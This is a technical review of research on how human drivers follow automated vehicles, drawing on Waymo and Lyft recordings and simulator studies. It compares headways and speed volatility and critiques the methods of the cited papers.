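For small swings in speed, the ratio of the follower's swing to the leader's at each frequency doesn't depend on the size of the swing. If the leader's speed swings 19 per cent less at every frequency, the follower's speed also swings 19 per cent less. Mahdinia's result could therefore arise without any driver behaving differently.

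Lu, Tan and Zhang (2023), in *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, came close to testing this in ordinary traffic. From the recordings of Waymo's AVs, they took 108 stretches in which a human driver followed an AV and 291 in which one followed another human driver, each about 20 s long. On the time-varying measure, volatility was 22 per cent lower for the AVs than for the human leaders (0.42 against 0.54). It was 19 per cent lower for drivers following AVs than for those following human drivers (0.44 against 0.54).

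Across all the pairs, the leader's volatility and the follower's had a correlation of 0.786. Part of that must come from the traffic lights and queues that both cars met, so the figure overstates the leader's effect on the follower.

Lu and colleagues then matched the leaders by picking 50 pairs of stretches in which an AV and a human leader had nearly the same speeds over time. The followers' volatility was 0.48 behind AVs and 0.50 behind HVs, which was no longer a significant difference. With only 50 pairs, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance, but the gap had also shrunk from 19 per cent to 4 per cent. Lu and colleagues conclude that an AV which moves like a human leader has no additional effect on its follower.

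Matching also removed an apparent change in drivers' habits. Besides the IDM, Lu and colleagues fitted a model with a constant for how sharply a driver brakes at a given level of risk. The constant averaged 10.2 behind AVs and 13.8 behind HVs (p < 0.001), which seems to mean people brake more gently behind AVs. Among the matched pairs it was 13.9 and 15.4, and the difference was not significant. Fitted constants are supposed to describe the driver, but they evidently also depend on what the leader did.

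Zhao and colleagues found no effect from an AV that drivers couldn't recognise. This may be partly because the lead car held a constant speed in some of their tests, which left little difference in smoothness for a follower to respond to.

Following a steadier vehicle does not always make a driver steadier or safer. Reddy and colleagues cite another analysis of Waymo's recordings in which drivers behind AVs had less variable speeds than drivers behind HVs in fast traffic, but more variable speeds in slow traffic. That analysis measured variability by the standard deviation of speed, which also counts gradual speeding up or slowing down, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Lu's finding.

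An AV that brakes smoothly is still hard to follow if it brakes when a person would not. In a master's thesis at Texas A&M on people who follow an AV, Sharma (2019) warns that a mismatch between the two vehicles' braking and accelerating decisions can lead to rear-end near-crashes.

Driving among smoother cars also seems to have little effect on how people follow afterward. In Reddy and colleagues' simulator, drivers who had just driven among AV-style cars showed no significant change in any of the IDM constants, and the estimated change in T was 0.06 s (p = 0.76).

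### Whether the driver becomes more predictable

Zhang and Talebpour argue that the Texas A&M drivers did change, in a way that averages and the standard IDM fail to capture. Their first evidence comes from dynamic time warping, which compares two recordings that may be out of step by stretching and compressing the time axis until they line up as well as possible, then adding up the remaining differences. In their worked example, one driver's two speed records were 27.8 km/h apart when compared moment by moment and 9.4 km/h apart after alignment, because they had similar shapes but one lagged behind the other.

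They computed this distance between each driver's run behind the AV profile and the matching run behind the human one, for speed, acceleration, relative speed, time headway and spacing. The distances were largest for spacing and smallest for acceleration. They conclude that drivers kept their spacing differently behind the AV, and that Mahdinia and colleagues missed this because they compared summary statistics.

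This argument has several problems. A warping distance has no direction, so it can't show whether drivers followed more closely or hung back. It also counts any difference between two runs, including differences that arise only because the leader moved differently. A fairer baseline would have been the distance between two runs by the same driver behind the same profile.

Ranking the five measures is also doubtful, because Zhang and Talebpour rescaled each measure's distances so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. A high typical value for spacing therefore means that most of its distances lay near the top of their own range, not that spacing changed more than speed did.

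The second piece of evidence comes from a version of the IDM that adds a random error to the simulated driver's acceleration every tenth of a second. The standard deviation of that error, σ, is a sixth constant. None of the five ordinary constants differed significantly between the two conditions, but σ averaged 0.38 behind the human profile and 0.11 behind the AV profile (p < 0.0001). If the errors are independent, they would typically shift the driver's speed by 0.38 m/s over ten seconds behind the human profile and by 0.11 m/s behind the AV profile, before any correction. Zhang and Talebpour take this to mean that people drive with less uncertainty behind an AV.

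That is a large difference, but it may not reflect the drivers' own behaviour. Whatever the IDM fails to predict goes into σ, and a jerkier leader creates more opportunities for error. The fitting method also tends to favour a small σ, however erratic the driver was. Zhang and Talebpour chose σ to minimise the error between simulated and recorded speeds over ten random simulations, and random errors unrelated to the driver's real ones generally make a simulation fit worse. Measuring how widely each driver's actual accelerations scattered around the IDM's would be more direct. The fitted maximum acceleration was also 1.00 m/s² in practically every run, which suggests that the search had hit a limit.

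Zhang and Talebpour think the IDM constants stayed the same because the model failed to capture a change in drivers' behaviour. A simpler explanation is that the drivers applied the same rules to a leader that drove more smoothly.

In Reddy and colleagues' regressions, about half the variation in T that the measured factors didn't explain was between drivers, and the other half was between drives by the same person. A study with one drive per condition couldn't distinguish this variation between drives from an effect of the lead vehicle. Participants' T values were more alike behind a recognisable AV after a drive among AV-style cars, but that comparison can't show whether each person drove more consistently or people became more like one another.

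Research on how the vehicle ahead affects the following driver is moving towards models that also include differences between drivers. In a 2026 simulator study, Chen and colleagues fitted a car-following model whose constants depend on the type of vehicle ahead, and compared the size of that effect with the differences between drivers.

### Further back in the line

If a smooth lead vehicle steadies the driver behind it, the effect might pass down a line of cars. Field tests with longer lines have had mixed results.

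The best-known tests took place on a 260 m single-lane circular track in Tucson, Arizona. *A comparison study on the growth pattern of traffic oscillations* (2018) describes runs with 19 to 22 vehicles, only one of which could switch to automated speed control. On such a track, stop-and-go waves appear without any obstacle because drivers respond late and overcorrect. Zhang and Talebpour cite the experiments as evidence that one automated car, less than 5 per cent of the traffic, can damp these waves.

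A person can carry out the control strategy without automation. In one run, a trained driver steered the special car by hand and held 6.26 m/s, and later 7.15 m/s, instead of closing each gap as it opened. The gap ahead then absorbs the next slowdown, so the driver behind has less to react to.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, used an open line of cars instead of a ring. The first car held a constant speed, and six AVs, spread evenly through the line, each kept a time gap of 1.5 s. The researchers varied the share of AVs by adding human drivers.

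| Vehicles in the line | AVs | Growth of speed oscillations along the line |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | only slight |
| 10 | 6 | significantly reduced by the AVs |
| 13 | 6 | no significant effect of the AVs |
| 20 | 6 | no significant effect of the AVs |

The basic IDM could not produce this result. If the leader held a constant speed and every car started at the right distance, the simulated cars would hold their speed exactly and no oscillation would begin. The fluctuations came from the human drivers. Zheng and colleagues criticize most simulations of mixed traffic for giving human drivers fixed rules with no randomness.

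That limits how far down the line an AV can smooth traffic. The driver directly behind an AV follows a steady vehicle but adds some fluctuation. The next driver responds to that fluctuation, adds more, and may amplify its slower swings. In the IDM example, each driver enlarges a one-minute swing by about 2 per cent, so after 20 cars it would be nearly 50 per cent larger. The lines of 13 and 20 vehicles had too few AVs to cancel the fluctuation added by the human drivers between them.

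The AVs drove more steadily, but the vehicles packed more closely and the flow rose as human drivers made up more of the line. The people therefore probably left less room, on average, than the AVs did.

Not all automated cars drive smoothly. Zheng and colleagues cite several tests in which commercial driver-assistance systems were "string unstable", meaning that each car in a line braked or accelerated more than the one ahead of it. In one test with four vehicles, consecutive cars using adaptive cruise control, which automatically keeps a set gap, were unstable because each responded late. A person following the last car would face a larger disturbance than the one at the front of the line. Since people drive more steadily behind a smooth AV, this person would presumably drive less steadily.

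## What recordings of ordinary traffic show about following distance

In the recordings that Waymo's and Lyft's AVs made on public roads, people follow AVs at about the same distance as other cars, or a little closer in slow traffic. Most reported differences are 0.2 s or less. One study found a difference of a second, but it used less than two hours of AV-following from Lyft's recordings and compared it mostly with traffic recorded about 14 years earlier.

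### From sensor readings to pairs of vehicles

An AV measures its surroundings with cameras and lidars. A lidar measures distance by timing how long a pulse of laser light takes to return. Software groups the resulting points into objects, puts a box around each and tracks the boxes from one reading to the next, usually ten times a second. The lidars scan in every direction, so the recording includes the car behind. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives the detection range as 75 m or more.

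When a human driver follows an AV, that AV makes the recording and gets its own position from its navigation system. For pairs of human-driven cars, an AV driving nearby measures both cars from outside, so every driver in this comparison group had an AV close by, perhaps in the next lane. If some of them were reacting to it, the two groups would look more alike than if the comparison came from a road without AVs.

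Li and colleagues searched Lyft's recordings in two passes. They first checked the recordings at intervals of one to five seconds for pairs of cars that met the basic rules on distance and road shape, were no more than 1.75 m apart sideways and were on the same side of any traffic light. They then checked each candidate pair frame by frame, keeping only those in which both cars pointed within about 5 degrees of the lane's direction and averaged more than 1 m/s.

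The raw positions are too noisy for studying acceleration. If each position is wrong by only 2 cm, the error changes direction at every reading, and readings are 0.1 s apart, the calculated acceleration is wrong by 8 m/s², about as much as an emergency stop. Li and colleagues looked for motion that no car could produce, such as a rate of change of acceleration that reversed direction more than once a second. About a third of the AV data and a quarter of the HV data failed that test. The researchers filled the breaks with the smoothest curve joining the two ends. They estimated the AVs' speeds with a Kalman filter, which weighs each measurement against a prediction from the previous one, and used another filter to remove the remaining rapid fluctuations from the accelerations. Afterwards, less than 0.5 per cent of the data failed the test.

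Smoothing the data barely affects measured spacing, but measured volatility depends partly on how much fluctuation the filter removes. Each team smoothed its data differently, so volatility figures are hard to compare across papers.

The Lyft pairs cover 220 hours behind AVs and 240 hours behind HVs, about 15,000 km in all. Li and colleagues' abstract gives ten times that distance, which would require an average speed of about 330 km/h. The average speed was 32 km/h behind AVs and 34 km/h behind HVs. A driver who followed an AV round a bend could count as two pairs. The data release, *Large Car-following Dataset Based on Lyft level-5* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), includes driver identifiers for the pairs behind AVs, so analysts can allow for this.

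Li and colleagues aimed to prepare the data rather than test for an effect. They note a clear difference between the distributions of time gaps behind automated and human-driven vehicles but give no averages.

### Small samples from Waymo

Waymo published its recordings in two parts. The perception part has 1,000 clips of 20 seconds each, less than six hours in total, from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. The motion part has 103,354 clips, or 574 hours.

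Hu and colleagues used only the perception part, because in many of the motion clips the AV was merging, turning or changing lanes. They picked out pairs by watching animations of the clips, and left out any involving lorries, buses, lane changes or traffic signals. This gave them 274 HV-following-AV pairs and 1,032 HV-following-HV pairs. Time headway did not differ significantly between the two groups in any of four speed bands up to 74 km/h. The average time followers took to respond to a change in the leader's speed did not differ significantly either, at 1.84 s behind an AV and 1.80 s behind an HV.

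They also fitted the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). To check whether 20 s clips were long enough, they simulated followers with known constants behind real Waymo leaders and tried to recover those constants. They recovered the safe time headway T reliably in almost every case, and recovered the jam spacing better when the clip included a standstill. In the real data, T did not differ significantly between drivers following automated vehicles and drivers following human-driven ones.

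Drivers stopped closer behind AVs than behind HVs. Counting the leader's length, they stopped 6.73 m behind an AV and 7.88 m behind an HV. The fitted jam spacing, which leaves out vehicle length, was about 1 m smaller behind AVs. Reddy and colleagues found a roughly similar difference with a very different method: people in their simulator stopped 1.3 to 1.6 m closer to a car that looked automated. Hu and colleagues suggest that drivers pull up closer out of curiosity. Part of the difference could come from the sensors. If they underestimate an ordinary car's length, they overestimate the gap behind it, and Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on the Waymo data did not correct for unstable vehicle lengths.

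The averages of 2.23 s behind AVs and 2.38 s behind HVs that Reddy and colleagues cite come from another analysis of Waymo's recordings, *Characterizing car-following behaviors of human drivers when following automated vehicles* (Wen, Cui and Jian, 2022). Its findings are compatible with Hu and colleagues', although Li and colleagues describe the two as contradictory and attribute the disagreement to small samples. Hu and colleagues' fitted distribution of human headways implies a standard deviation of about 1.6 s. With that much spread, samples of 274 and 1,032 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 s, which is twice the difference in the 2022 analysis.

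A follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague, *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors* (Wen, Jian and He, 2023), may explain where the 0.15 s came from. They took 264 events in which a human driver followed an automated vehicle, and 1,376 in which one followed another human driver, from both parts of the Waymo data. Each event lasted at least 15 s on a straight road, with the follower moving faster than 10 km/h. They grouped the drivers by speed, acceleration, spacing and headway, and analysed the two main groups.

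| Drivers | Mean headway behind AVs | Mean headway behind HVs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 s (89 drivers) | 2.69 s (892 drivers) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 s (112 drivers) | 1.98 s (358 drivers) |
| Both clusters together | 2.46 s | 2.48 s |

Within each cluster, drivers kept longer headways behind AVs. The difference disappears when the clusters are combined, because 56 per cent of the drivers following AVs were in the aggressive cluster, compared with 29 per cent of those following HVs. The researchers left out the smaller clusters, which held 63 of the 264 drivers following AVs and 126 of the 1,376 following HVs.

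If the 2022 averages come from the same events, measured in the same way, the drivers in those smaller clusters must have kept headways of only about 1.4 to 1.5 s. The shorter average behind AVs would then come almost entirely from the larger share of such drivers, 24 per cent against 9 per cent, and not from drivers in general following more closely. Because Wen and colleagues clustered partly on speed, a small cluster could simply be people on a faster or busier road rather than a particular type of person.

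### Closer when slow, further back when fast

Huang, Wen and colleagues, in *Sharing the Road*, modelled how the difference in time gap changes with speed. They used 229 events in which a human driver followed an AV and 1,246 in which one followed an HV, selected from the Waymo data by similar rules. Below 45 km/h, drivers kept a shorter time gap behind AVs than behind HVs. Above 85 km/h they kept a longer one, and between those speeds there was no significant difference. They estimated by regression that the gap behind an AV is about 0.19 s shorter at 30 km/h and 0.2 s longer at 100 km/h.

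The effect of speed could explain why studies disagree about the average. At 35 km/h, a typical speed in Wen and colleagues' events, Huang's regression gives a gap about 0.16 s shorter behind AVs, almost the same as the 2022 difference. A sample with more fast roads would show a smaller or reversed difference.

The finding for slow traffic is better supported than the one for fast traffic. Wen and colleagues' AV followers reached top speeds of about 12 m/s (44 km/h) on average, so few of Huang's events can have come close to 85 km/h. The result for fast traffic probably comes from extending a straight line beyond most of the data. The note below the regression table in Huang's paper also wrongly gives following an HV as the baseline, which would reverse the direction of the results. The slopes in the text fit only if following an AV is the baseline.

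Wen and colleagues also used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's preferences from their behaviour. The results give some support to the idea that drivers hang back as speeds rise. At 43 to 58 km/h, the non-aggressive drivers seemed to prefer travelling slightly slower than the AV ahead, and the preferred difference grew with speed.

To explain their results, Huang and colleagues suggest that drivers may be curious about an AV and feel that tailgating it is manageable at low speed, but may trust it less than an ordinary car at higher speeds. The researchers had no information about what the drivers were thinking, and they acknowledge that Waymo may have changed its software while it was collecting the data.

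### Conflicting reports about steadiness

Later papers give conflicting accounts of what the 2022 Waymo analysis found about drivers' speeds behind AVs. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* reports that they varied more, but Li and colleagues cite the analysis as finding that they varied less, as do Sun, Huang and He (2024) in *Characterizing Heterogeneous Car-Following Behaviors of Human Drivers in Mixed Traffic*.

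Lower volatility is very likely the correct reading. In Wen and colleagues' follow-up, the standard deviation of the follower's speed was 20 per cent lower behind AVs for non-aggressive drivers (1.02 against 1.27 m/s) and 13 per cent lower for aggressive drivers (1.79 against 2.05 m/s). The cut-in paper also misreports other studies. It cites Soni and colleagues as finding shorter headways behind an AV, but their difference was not significant. It also cites Rahmati and colleagues as finding greater speed variance, although Mahdinia's reanalysis of the same runs found less.

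Huang and colleagues' paper is inconsistent on this point. The abstract reports a larger standard deviation of speed behind AVs at high speed, but the results section reports a smaller one whenever the leader was travelling faster than 43 km/h. The regression slopes in the text are consistent with the results section.

Studies also disagree about time to collision (TTC). Li and colleagues cite the 2022 analysis for longer TTCs behind AVs, which would be safer, while Lu and colleagues, also using Waymo data, found no change in safety. Two other analyses of Waymo data suggest that following an AV can be less safe. Hu and colleagues counted the moments when the TTC was under 2 s and the follower needed to brake harder than 3.35 m/s² to avoid a crash. These made up 0.28 per cent of readings behind AVs and 0.19 per cent behind HVs, but with so few dangerous readings and only 274 drivers behind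 AVs, a few drivers could account for the difference. Huang and colleagues found shorter TTCs behind AVs above 38 km/h and longer ones below 15 km/h.

### A difference of a whole second

Zhang and colleagues, who tried to infer when a driver had noticed the AV, report a much larger effect. They compared drivers behind Lyft's AVs with drivers behind HVs. The HV data came from Lyft's recordings from October 2019 to March 2020 and from Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM), a US government collection from 2005 and 2006. NGSIM covers the US-101 and I-80 motorways and Lankershim Boulevard, a city street in Los Angeles. The estimated headway was 1.06 s shorter behind AVs and varied less. At 32 km/h, the average speed behind Lyft's AVs, that difference is more than 9 m.

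Zhang and colleagues sampled one reading a second, and only 5,774 of their 537,060 readings came from drivers behind AVs. That is 1.6 hours, compared with the 220 hours that Li and colleagues found in Lyft's recordings. To balance the groups, Zhang and colleagues then drew 25 readings at random for each combination of conditions. The degrees of freedom in their results imply a final sample of 325 readings, about 50 of them behind AVs.

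The comparison also mixes different places and years. About 150 of the roughly 275 readings behind HVs came from motorways in 2005, while every reading behind an AV came from the right-hand lane of one urban route. Speed, congestion and road layout all affect headway, and no AV drove on the NGSIM roads, so the data can't show how people would have followed one there. *FollowNet*, a benchmark of several car-following datasets, shows how much the choice of place matters. Lyft's pairs have the largest average spacing and Waymo's the smallest, although both companies recorded drivers around AVs.

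Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of data source (p = 0.85) or road type (p = 0.15), which is some evidence that place and year don't explain the full one-second difference. But the comparison of sources covered only drivers behind HVs, and with so few readings, a difference of a third of a second could easily have gone undetected.

They also dropped the readings from before a driver had apparently noticed the AV, but applied no such filter to drivers behind HVs.

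The finding that headways varied less behind AVs is also weak. Pooling several roads and lanes increases the spread of headways even if every driver has the same habits, so the HV group should have varied more than the AV group anyway. In Wen and colleagues' Waymo clusters, headways varied slightly more behind AVs than behind HVs, with standard deviations of 0.89 s and 0.81 s for non-aggressive drivers and 0.58 s and 0.53 s for aggressive ones.

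Some of the printed figures cannot be right either. Zhang and colleagues give drivers behind AVs a median headway of 1.38 s, a mean of 0.41 s and a variance of 0.31. A mean and a median can't differ by more than one standard deviation, but these differ by 0.97 s and the standard deviation is only 0.56 s. The figures for drivers behind HVs (a median of 2.48 s, a mean of 0.85 s and a variance of 1.05) have the same problem. The means would make more sense as averages of the logarithm of headway, which would correspond to about 1.5 s and 2.3 s, but the paper does not label them that way.

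### Driving styles on Lyft's route

Sun and colleagues drew a much larger sample from the pairs that Li's team had prepared. They kept the events in which traffic was moving, 19,754 behind AVs and 22,840 behind HVs, and grouped them by six measures: the leader's average speed and how much that speed varied, and the follower's hardest braking, hardest acceleration, mean headway and minimum headway.

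They then compared following automated vehicles with following human-driven vehicles within each of the four styles. They used the time-varying measure of volatility and, for safety, the highest value of 1/TTC (the inverse of time to collision) in each event. A larger value means a closer call.

| Style | Events | Change in volatility behind AVs | Change in highest 1/TTC behind AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
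| Fast, short headway, gentle acceleration | 25,475 | +0.02 | +0.024 |
| Fast, short headway, hard acceleration | 2,837 | −0.03 (not significant) | +0.025 |
| Slow, moderate headway | 12,096 | −0.20 | +0.042 |
| Slow, long headway | 2,186 | −0.44 | +0.018 |

In slow traffic, drivers were steadier behind AVs. In fast traffic there was almost no difference, and Sun and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the increase of 0.02, because with samples this large even a negligible difference is statistically significant.

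Drivers had closer calls behind AVs than behind HVs in every style. If the shortest TTC behind an HV was 10 s, an increase of 0.042 in 1/TTC would reduce it to about 7 s. Sun and colleagues suggest that drivers find an AV's changes of speed harder to predict. But the highest 1/TTC in an event also tends to rise with the event's length, and in Li's full dataset pairs lasted about 27 s on average behind AVs and 20 s behind HVs. If that difference remained in Sun's selection, longer recordings would produce some of the effect without any change in driving.

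Drivers in the "slow, long headway" style kept more than 4 s, and those in the "slow, moderate headway" style slightly over 2 s. The odds of a driver being in the long-headway style rather than the moderate one were a third as high behind an AV as behind an HV. This fits with Hu's finding in queues and Huang's below 45 km/h, and suggests that any tendency to follow AVs more closely is strongest in slow traffic.

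However, the styles partly reflect traffic conditions. Because the grouping used the leader's speed, a driver could change style just by reaching a busier street. The odds of being in the fast, gentle style instead of the slow, moderate one were about half as high behind AVs, but this may only mean that Lyft's cars spent more time in slow traffic. Sun and colleagues accept that the AVs' own speed patterns could explain the differences, and call for a study that matches leaders by speed, as Lu and colleagues did with a much smaller sample from Waymo.

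### Old recordings in new papers

More recent research still uses recordings from these fleets. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) fits headway distributions to the Waymo and Lyft recordings and to three datasets of human drivers. It discards every headway under 0.5 s as too short to be safe, so it can't show whether such headways are more common behind AVs. The 2026 cut-in paper uses Waymo's motion data, first released in 2021. The drivers in these recordings met AVs when few people had seen one, so the results may not describe people who now pass driverless taxis every day.

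The table lists the main comparisons, with differences given for drivers behind AVs relative to drivers behind HVs.

| Study | Recordings | Pairs behind AVs and HVs | Difference in following distance | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Cui and Jian | Waymo | 264 and 1,376, if the same events as the follow-up | Headway 0.15 s shorter | Speed probably less volatile |
| Hu and colleagues | Waymo | 274 and 1,032 | Headway not significantly different; about 1 m closer in queues | Wide scatter of spacing in both groups |
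| Huang and colleagues | Waymo | 229 and 1,246 | Time gap shorter below 45 km/h, longer above 85 km/h | Speed varied less above 43 km/h, according to the results section |
| Wen and colleagues | Waymo | 201 and 1,250 in the two main clusters | Headway 0.06 s and 0.26 s longer within clusters; 0.02 s shorter overall | Headways varied slightly more within clusters |
| Zhang and colleagues | Lyft and NGSIM | About 50 and 275 single readings | Headway 1.06 s shorter | Variance of headway 0.31 against 1.05 |
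| Sun and colleagues | Lyft | 19,754 and 22,840 | No overall average; fewer long headways in slow traffic | Speed less volatile in slow traffic |

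## Other explanations for shorter headways behind automated vehicles

Average headways can be shorter behind AVs even if no driver treats AVs differently, because the readings behind AVs and HVs can come from different mixes of traffic. Suppose drivers keep a time gap of 1.6 s in steady traffic and 2.8 s in slow queues, whoever is ahead of them. If 70 per cent of the readings behind AVs come from steady traffic, the average gap behind AVs is 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 2.8 = 1.96 s. If only half of the readings behind HVs come from steady traffic, the average behind them is 2.20 s. The 0.24 s difference is larger than most of those found in Waymo's and Lyft's recordings.

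In *Beyond behavioural change*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used Lyft's recordings to examine three explanations other than a change in drivers' behaviour. Traffic may have been in a different state when the AVs were being followed, AVs may drive less variably than human leaders, and their typical way of driving may differ. The team found that all three contribute to the shorter headways.

Whether the shorter headways come from the traffic state or from how AVs drive affects what to expect on other roads. A difference in traffic state depends on where and when the company tested its cars, so it could disappear on another route. The way AVs drive affects the gap behind them wherever they go, which would change how many cars fit on a road even if the people behind AVs kept their usual driving habits.

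### Steady traffic and slow queues

Time gaps are longer in queues because drivers leave a couple of metres to the car ahead even at a standstill. Those metres add little to the time gap at 50 km/h but much more at walking pace. The simulated driver from the earlier IDM examples (T = 1.5 s, s₀ = 2 m, v₀ = 30 m/s) shows how much time gaps change with speed alone.

| Speed | Spacing | Time gap | Time headway behind a 4.7 m car |
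|---|---|---|---|
| 7 km/h | 5.0 m | 2.50 s | 4.85 s |
| 18 km/h | 9.5 m | 1.90 s | 2.84 s |
| 36 km/h | 17.1 m | 1.71 s | 2.18 s |
| 54 km/h | 25.3 m | 1.69 s | 2.00 s |

Between 36 and 54 km/h the time gap is almost constant, so a modest difference in speed there would have little effect on a comparison. Below about 20 km/h the time gap rises steeply as speed falls, and the headway, which includes the leader's length, rises even faster. The average therefore depends on the lowest speed included, and Li's cut-off (3.6 km/h) was much lower than Wen's (10 km/h).

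Comparing average speeds is a poor way to check whether speed explains a difference in time gaps. The averages for Li's two kinds of pair differed by only 2 km/h, which changes the simulated driver's time gap by about 0.01 s. But a driver who holds 36 km/h throughout has an average gap of 1.71 s, while one who spends half the readings at 7 km/h and half at 65 km/h has the same average speed and an average gap of 2.11 s. Two groups can therefore have the same average speed but differ by 0.4 s in average gap because one stopped and started more. Wen and colleagues' Waymo clusters show a similar effect from a changing mix of drivers.

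Comparing drivers at the same speed doesn't fully solve the problem, because speed varies with the type of road. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) reports that AVs kept shorter headways than might be expected at medium and high speeds, but notes that the fast AV recordings came from motorways, so the road may be part of the reason. The same problem applies to people following AVs. A driver doing 50 km/h past parked cars and pedestrians has more reason to leave room than a driver at the same speed in a motorway jam.

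### The leader's speed, acceleration and steadiness

An AV that keeps to the speed limit holds up more of the drivers behind it than a person who slightly exceeds the limit. If the simulated driver wants to do 60 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit, they would settle at a time gap of 3.8 s behind a person doing 57 km/h, who barely slows them down, and 2.3 s behind an AV doing 50 km/h. The IDM probably exaggerates the difference. The IDM+, which doesn't stretch the gap as a driver nears the desired speed, would give about 1.6 s in both cases. But the mechanism is plausible, since people do close up behind a car that is going slower than they would like.

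How the leader pulls away matters too. Imagine a driver who copies whatever the car ahead does, 1.5 s later, and stops 2 m behind it. If the leader sets off with a steady acceleration α, the follower's time gap on reaching a speed v is

time gap = 1.5 + 2/v + α · 1.5² / (2v)

At 5 m/s (18 km/h), the gap is 2.35 s behind a leader accelerating at 2 m/s² and 2.13 s behind one accelerating at 1 m/s². The follower is about 0.2 s closer to the gentler leader, with no change in the follower's behaviour.

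During braking, the last term changes sign. At the same speed, the follower is 1.45 s behind a leader that brakes at 2 m/s² and 1.68 s behind one that brakes at 1 m/s². A gentle AV would therefore seem to have closer followers in a sample made up mostly of cars leaving traffic lights, and more distant followers in a sample mostly of cars arriving at them. Traffic state and the leader's driving style can't be treated as separate causes, because a gentle leader's effect on headway depends on which part of the journey the analyst kept.

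Drivers also follow slightly further behind a leader whose speed fluctuates. In the IDM, the braking term is squared, so the simulated driver reacts more strongly to closing in than to dropping back at the same rate, and ends up further away on average. If the leader's speed swings 2 m/s either side of 15 m/s every 10 seconds, the simulated driver follows about 1.7 m further back on average than behind a leader at constant speed, which adds 0.11 s to the time gap. If the swing were a fifth smaller, about the difference Lu and colleagues measured between Waymo's AVs and human leaders, the addition would be 0.07 s. The steadier leader would shorten the gap by 0.04 s, far too little to explain the larger differences in the literature. The effect could be bigger at lower speeds, with more stopping and starting.

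Everyone who followed a Lyft AV was also behind much the same software, whereas people following HVs were behind cautious, hurried and distracted drivers. Jiao and colleagues emphasise that headways become reliably shorter only when the leaders' driving is uniform and stable. If they are right, the reduction might be smaller on a road with several companies' AVs. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* found that Lyft's AVs behaved more conservatively than Waymo's, which drove more like people. So an explanation that fits the headways in Lyft's recordings might not fit those in Waymo's.

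### Separating the leader's effect from the driver's

Jiao and colleagues tested their explanations with stratification and simulation. To stratify the data, they sorted it into groups recorded in similar conditions and compared AVs with HVs only within each group. In the example at the start of this section, the gap behind both kinds of vehicle is 1.6 s in steady traffic and 2.8 s in queues, so the 0.24 s difference disappears when steady traffic and queues are analysed separately.

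The calculation is less simple if drivers really do follow AVs more closely. Suppose they keep 1.5 s instead of 1.6 s behind AVs in steady traffic, and still keep 2.8 s in queues. The average behind AVs falls to 1.89 s, which is 0.31 s shorter than behind HVs. To estimate how much of that difference is due to driver behaviour, an analyst could recalculate the AV average with half the readings from steady traffic, as for HVs. This gives 2.15 s, so 0.05 s is due to driver behaviour. Or the analyst could recalculate the HV average with 70 per cent of readings from steady traffic, as for AVs. This gives 1.96 s, so 0.07 s is due to driver behaviour. Both methods are legitimate, so the percentage of a headway difference attributed to traffic state depends on which mix the analyst took as the standard. With three overlapping causes, there are more such choices to make.

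Stratification can also hide a real effect if the groups depend on how the follower drives. If "steady following" means that the follower's speed hardly changes, nervous drivers who keep tapping the brakes behind an AV drop out of that group, leaving the drivers the AV didn't bother. Grouping by the leader's movements and the surrounding traffic is safer, but grouping by how smoothly the leader drives removes any effect that smoothness has on headways. That is appropriate when asking whether drivers have changed their habits, but not when asking whether AVs shorten headways.

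A simulation replaces the follower with a formula. The analyst runs the same simulated driver, with the same constants, behind the recorded movements of AVs and then of human leaders. If the simulated driver also ends up closer behind the AVs, the leaders' movements are enough to produce at least part of the difference. The result depends on the formula, and the IDM and the IDM+ give completely different predictions for a driver stuck behind an AV at the speed limit. It also depends on the constants, and Lu and colleagues' results suggest that constants fitted to recordings partly reflect what the leader was doing.

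Because all three explanations contribute, the raw difference in headway overstates any change in drivers' habits. This does not establish how large any remaining change is. Some reactions would remain after applying both methods. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* reports that Lyft's conservative driving often provoked aggressive responses from the people around it. A driver who tailgates a Lyft AV out of impatience has changed behaviour, and no formula with fixed constants would reproduce that change.

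These problems affect distances in standing queues less. When both cars have stopped, their speeds and accelerations are zero, so the mix of traffic and the smoothness of the leader have little influence on the distance between them. The smaller standstill distances that Hu's and Reddy's teams found behind AVs are therefore better evidence of changed behaviour than a shorter average headway in moving traffic, despite the doubts about measured car lengths. Smaller standstill distances could also shorten average headways in slow traffic. At 7 km/h, a driver who leaves one metre less at a standstill, and otherwise drives the same way, has a time gap half a second shorter.

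### Following lorries more often

The mix of vehicles on the road can also shift the average headway. In a driving-simulator experiment at the University of New South Wales, Chen and colleagues set the share of automated lorries at 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the traffic on a three-lane motorway. All 63 participants drove at each of the four levels, in random order, in drives of about eight minutes. They were recruited by emailing students, and 51 of them were under 30. Three-quarters of the participants had a lane reserved for automated vehicles near the ramps, in one of three lengths, but this had no detectable effect on how they followed other vehicles.

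The main measure was the share of following time spent at time gaps under 1.5 s. It fell steadily from 28.5 to 18.1 per cent as automated lorries rose from a fifth to four-fifths of the traffic (p = 0.006 after correction for testing several outcomes). The share spent at gaps under 1.0 s fell from 13.9 to 7.7 per cent. From these figures alone, one might conclude that people become more careful as automated vehicles become more common.

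Chen and colleagues then separated the time spent behind lorries from the time spent behind cars. Participants spent 8 per cent of their following time behind lorries at the lowest level and 48 per cent at the highest. They kept longer gaps behind lorries than behind cars at every level, but their gaps behind each type didn't change as the share of lorries rose. Their average gap grew because they spent more time behind lorries.

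The published percentages allow a rough check. If the mix of leaders explains the whole fall, then

0.08 × (share of short gaps behind lorries) + 0.92 × (share behind cars) = 28.5%

0.48 × (share of short gaps behind lorries) + 0.52 × (share behind cars) = 18.1%

Solving the two equations gives short gaps for about 5 per cent of the time behind lorries and 31 per cent of the time behind cars. So the explanation holds only if drivers keep short gaps far more often behind cars than behind lorries.

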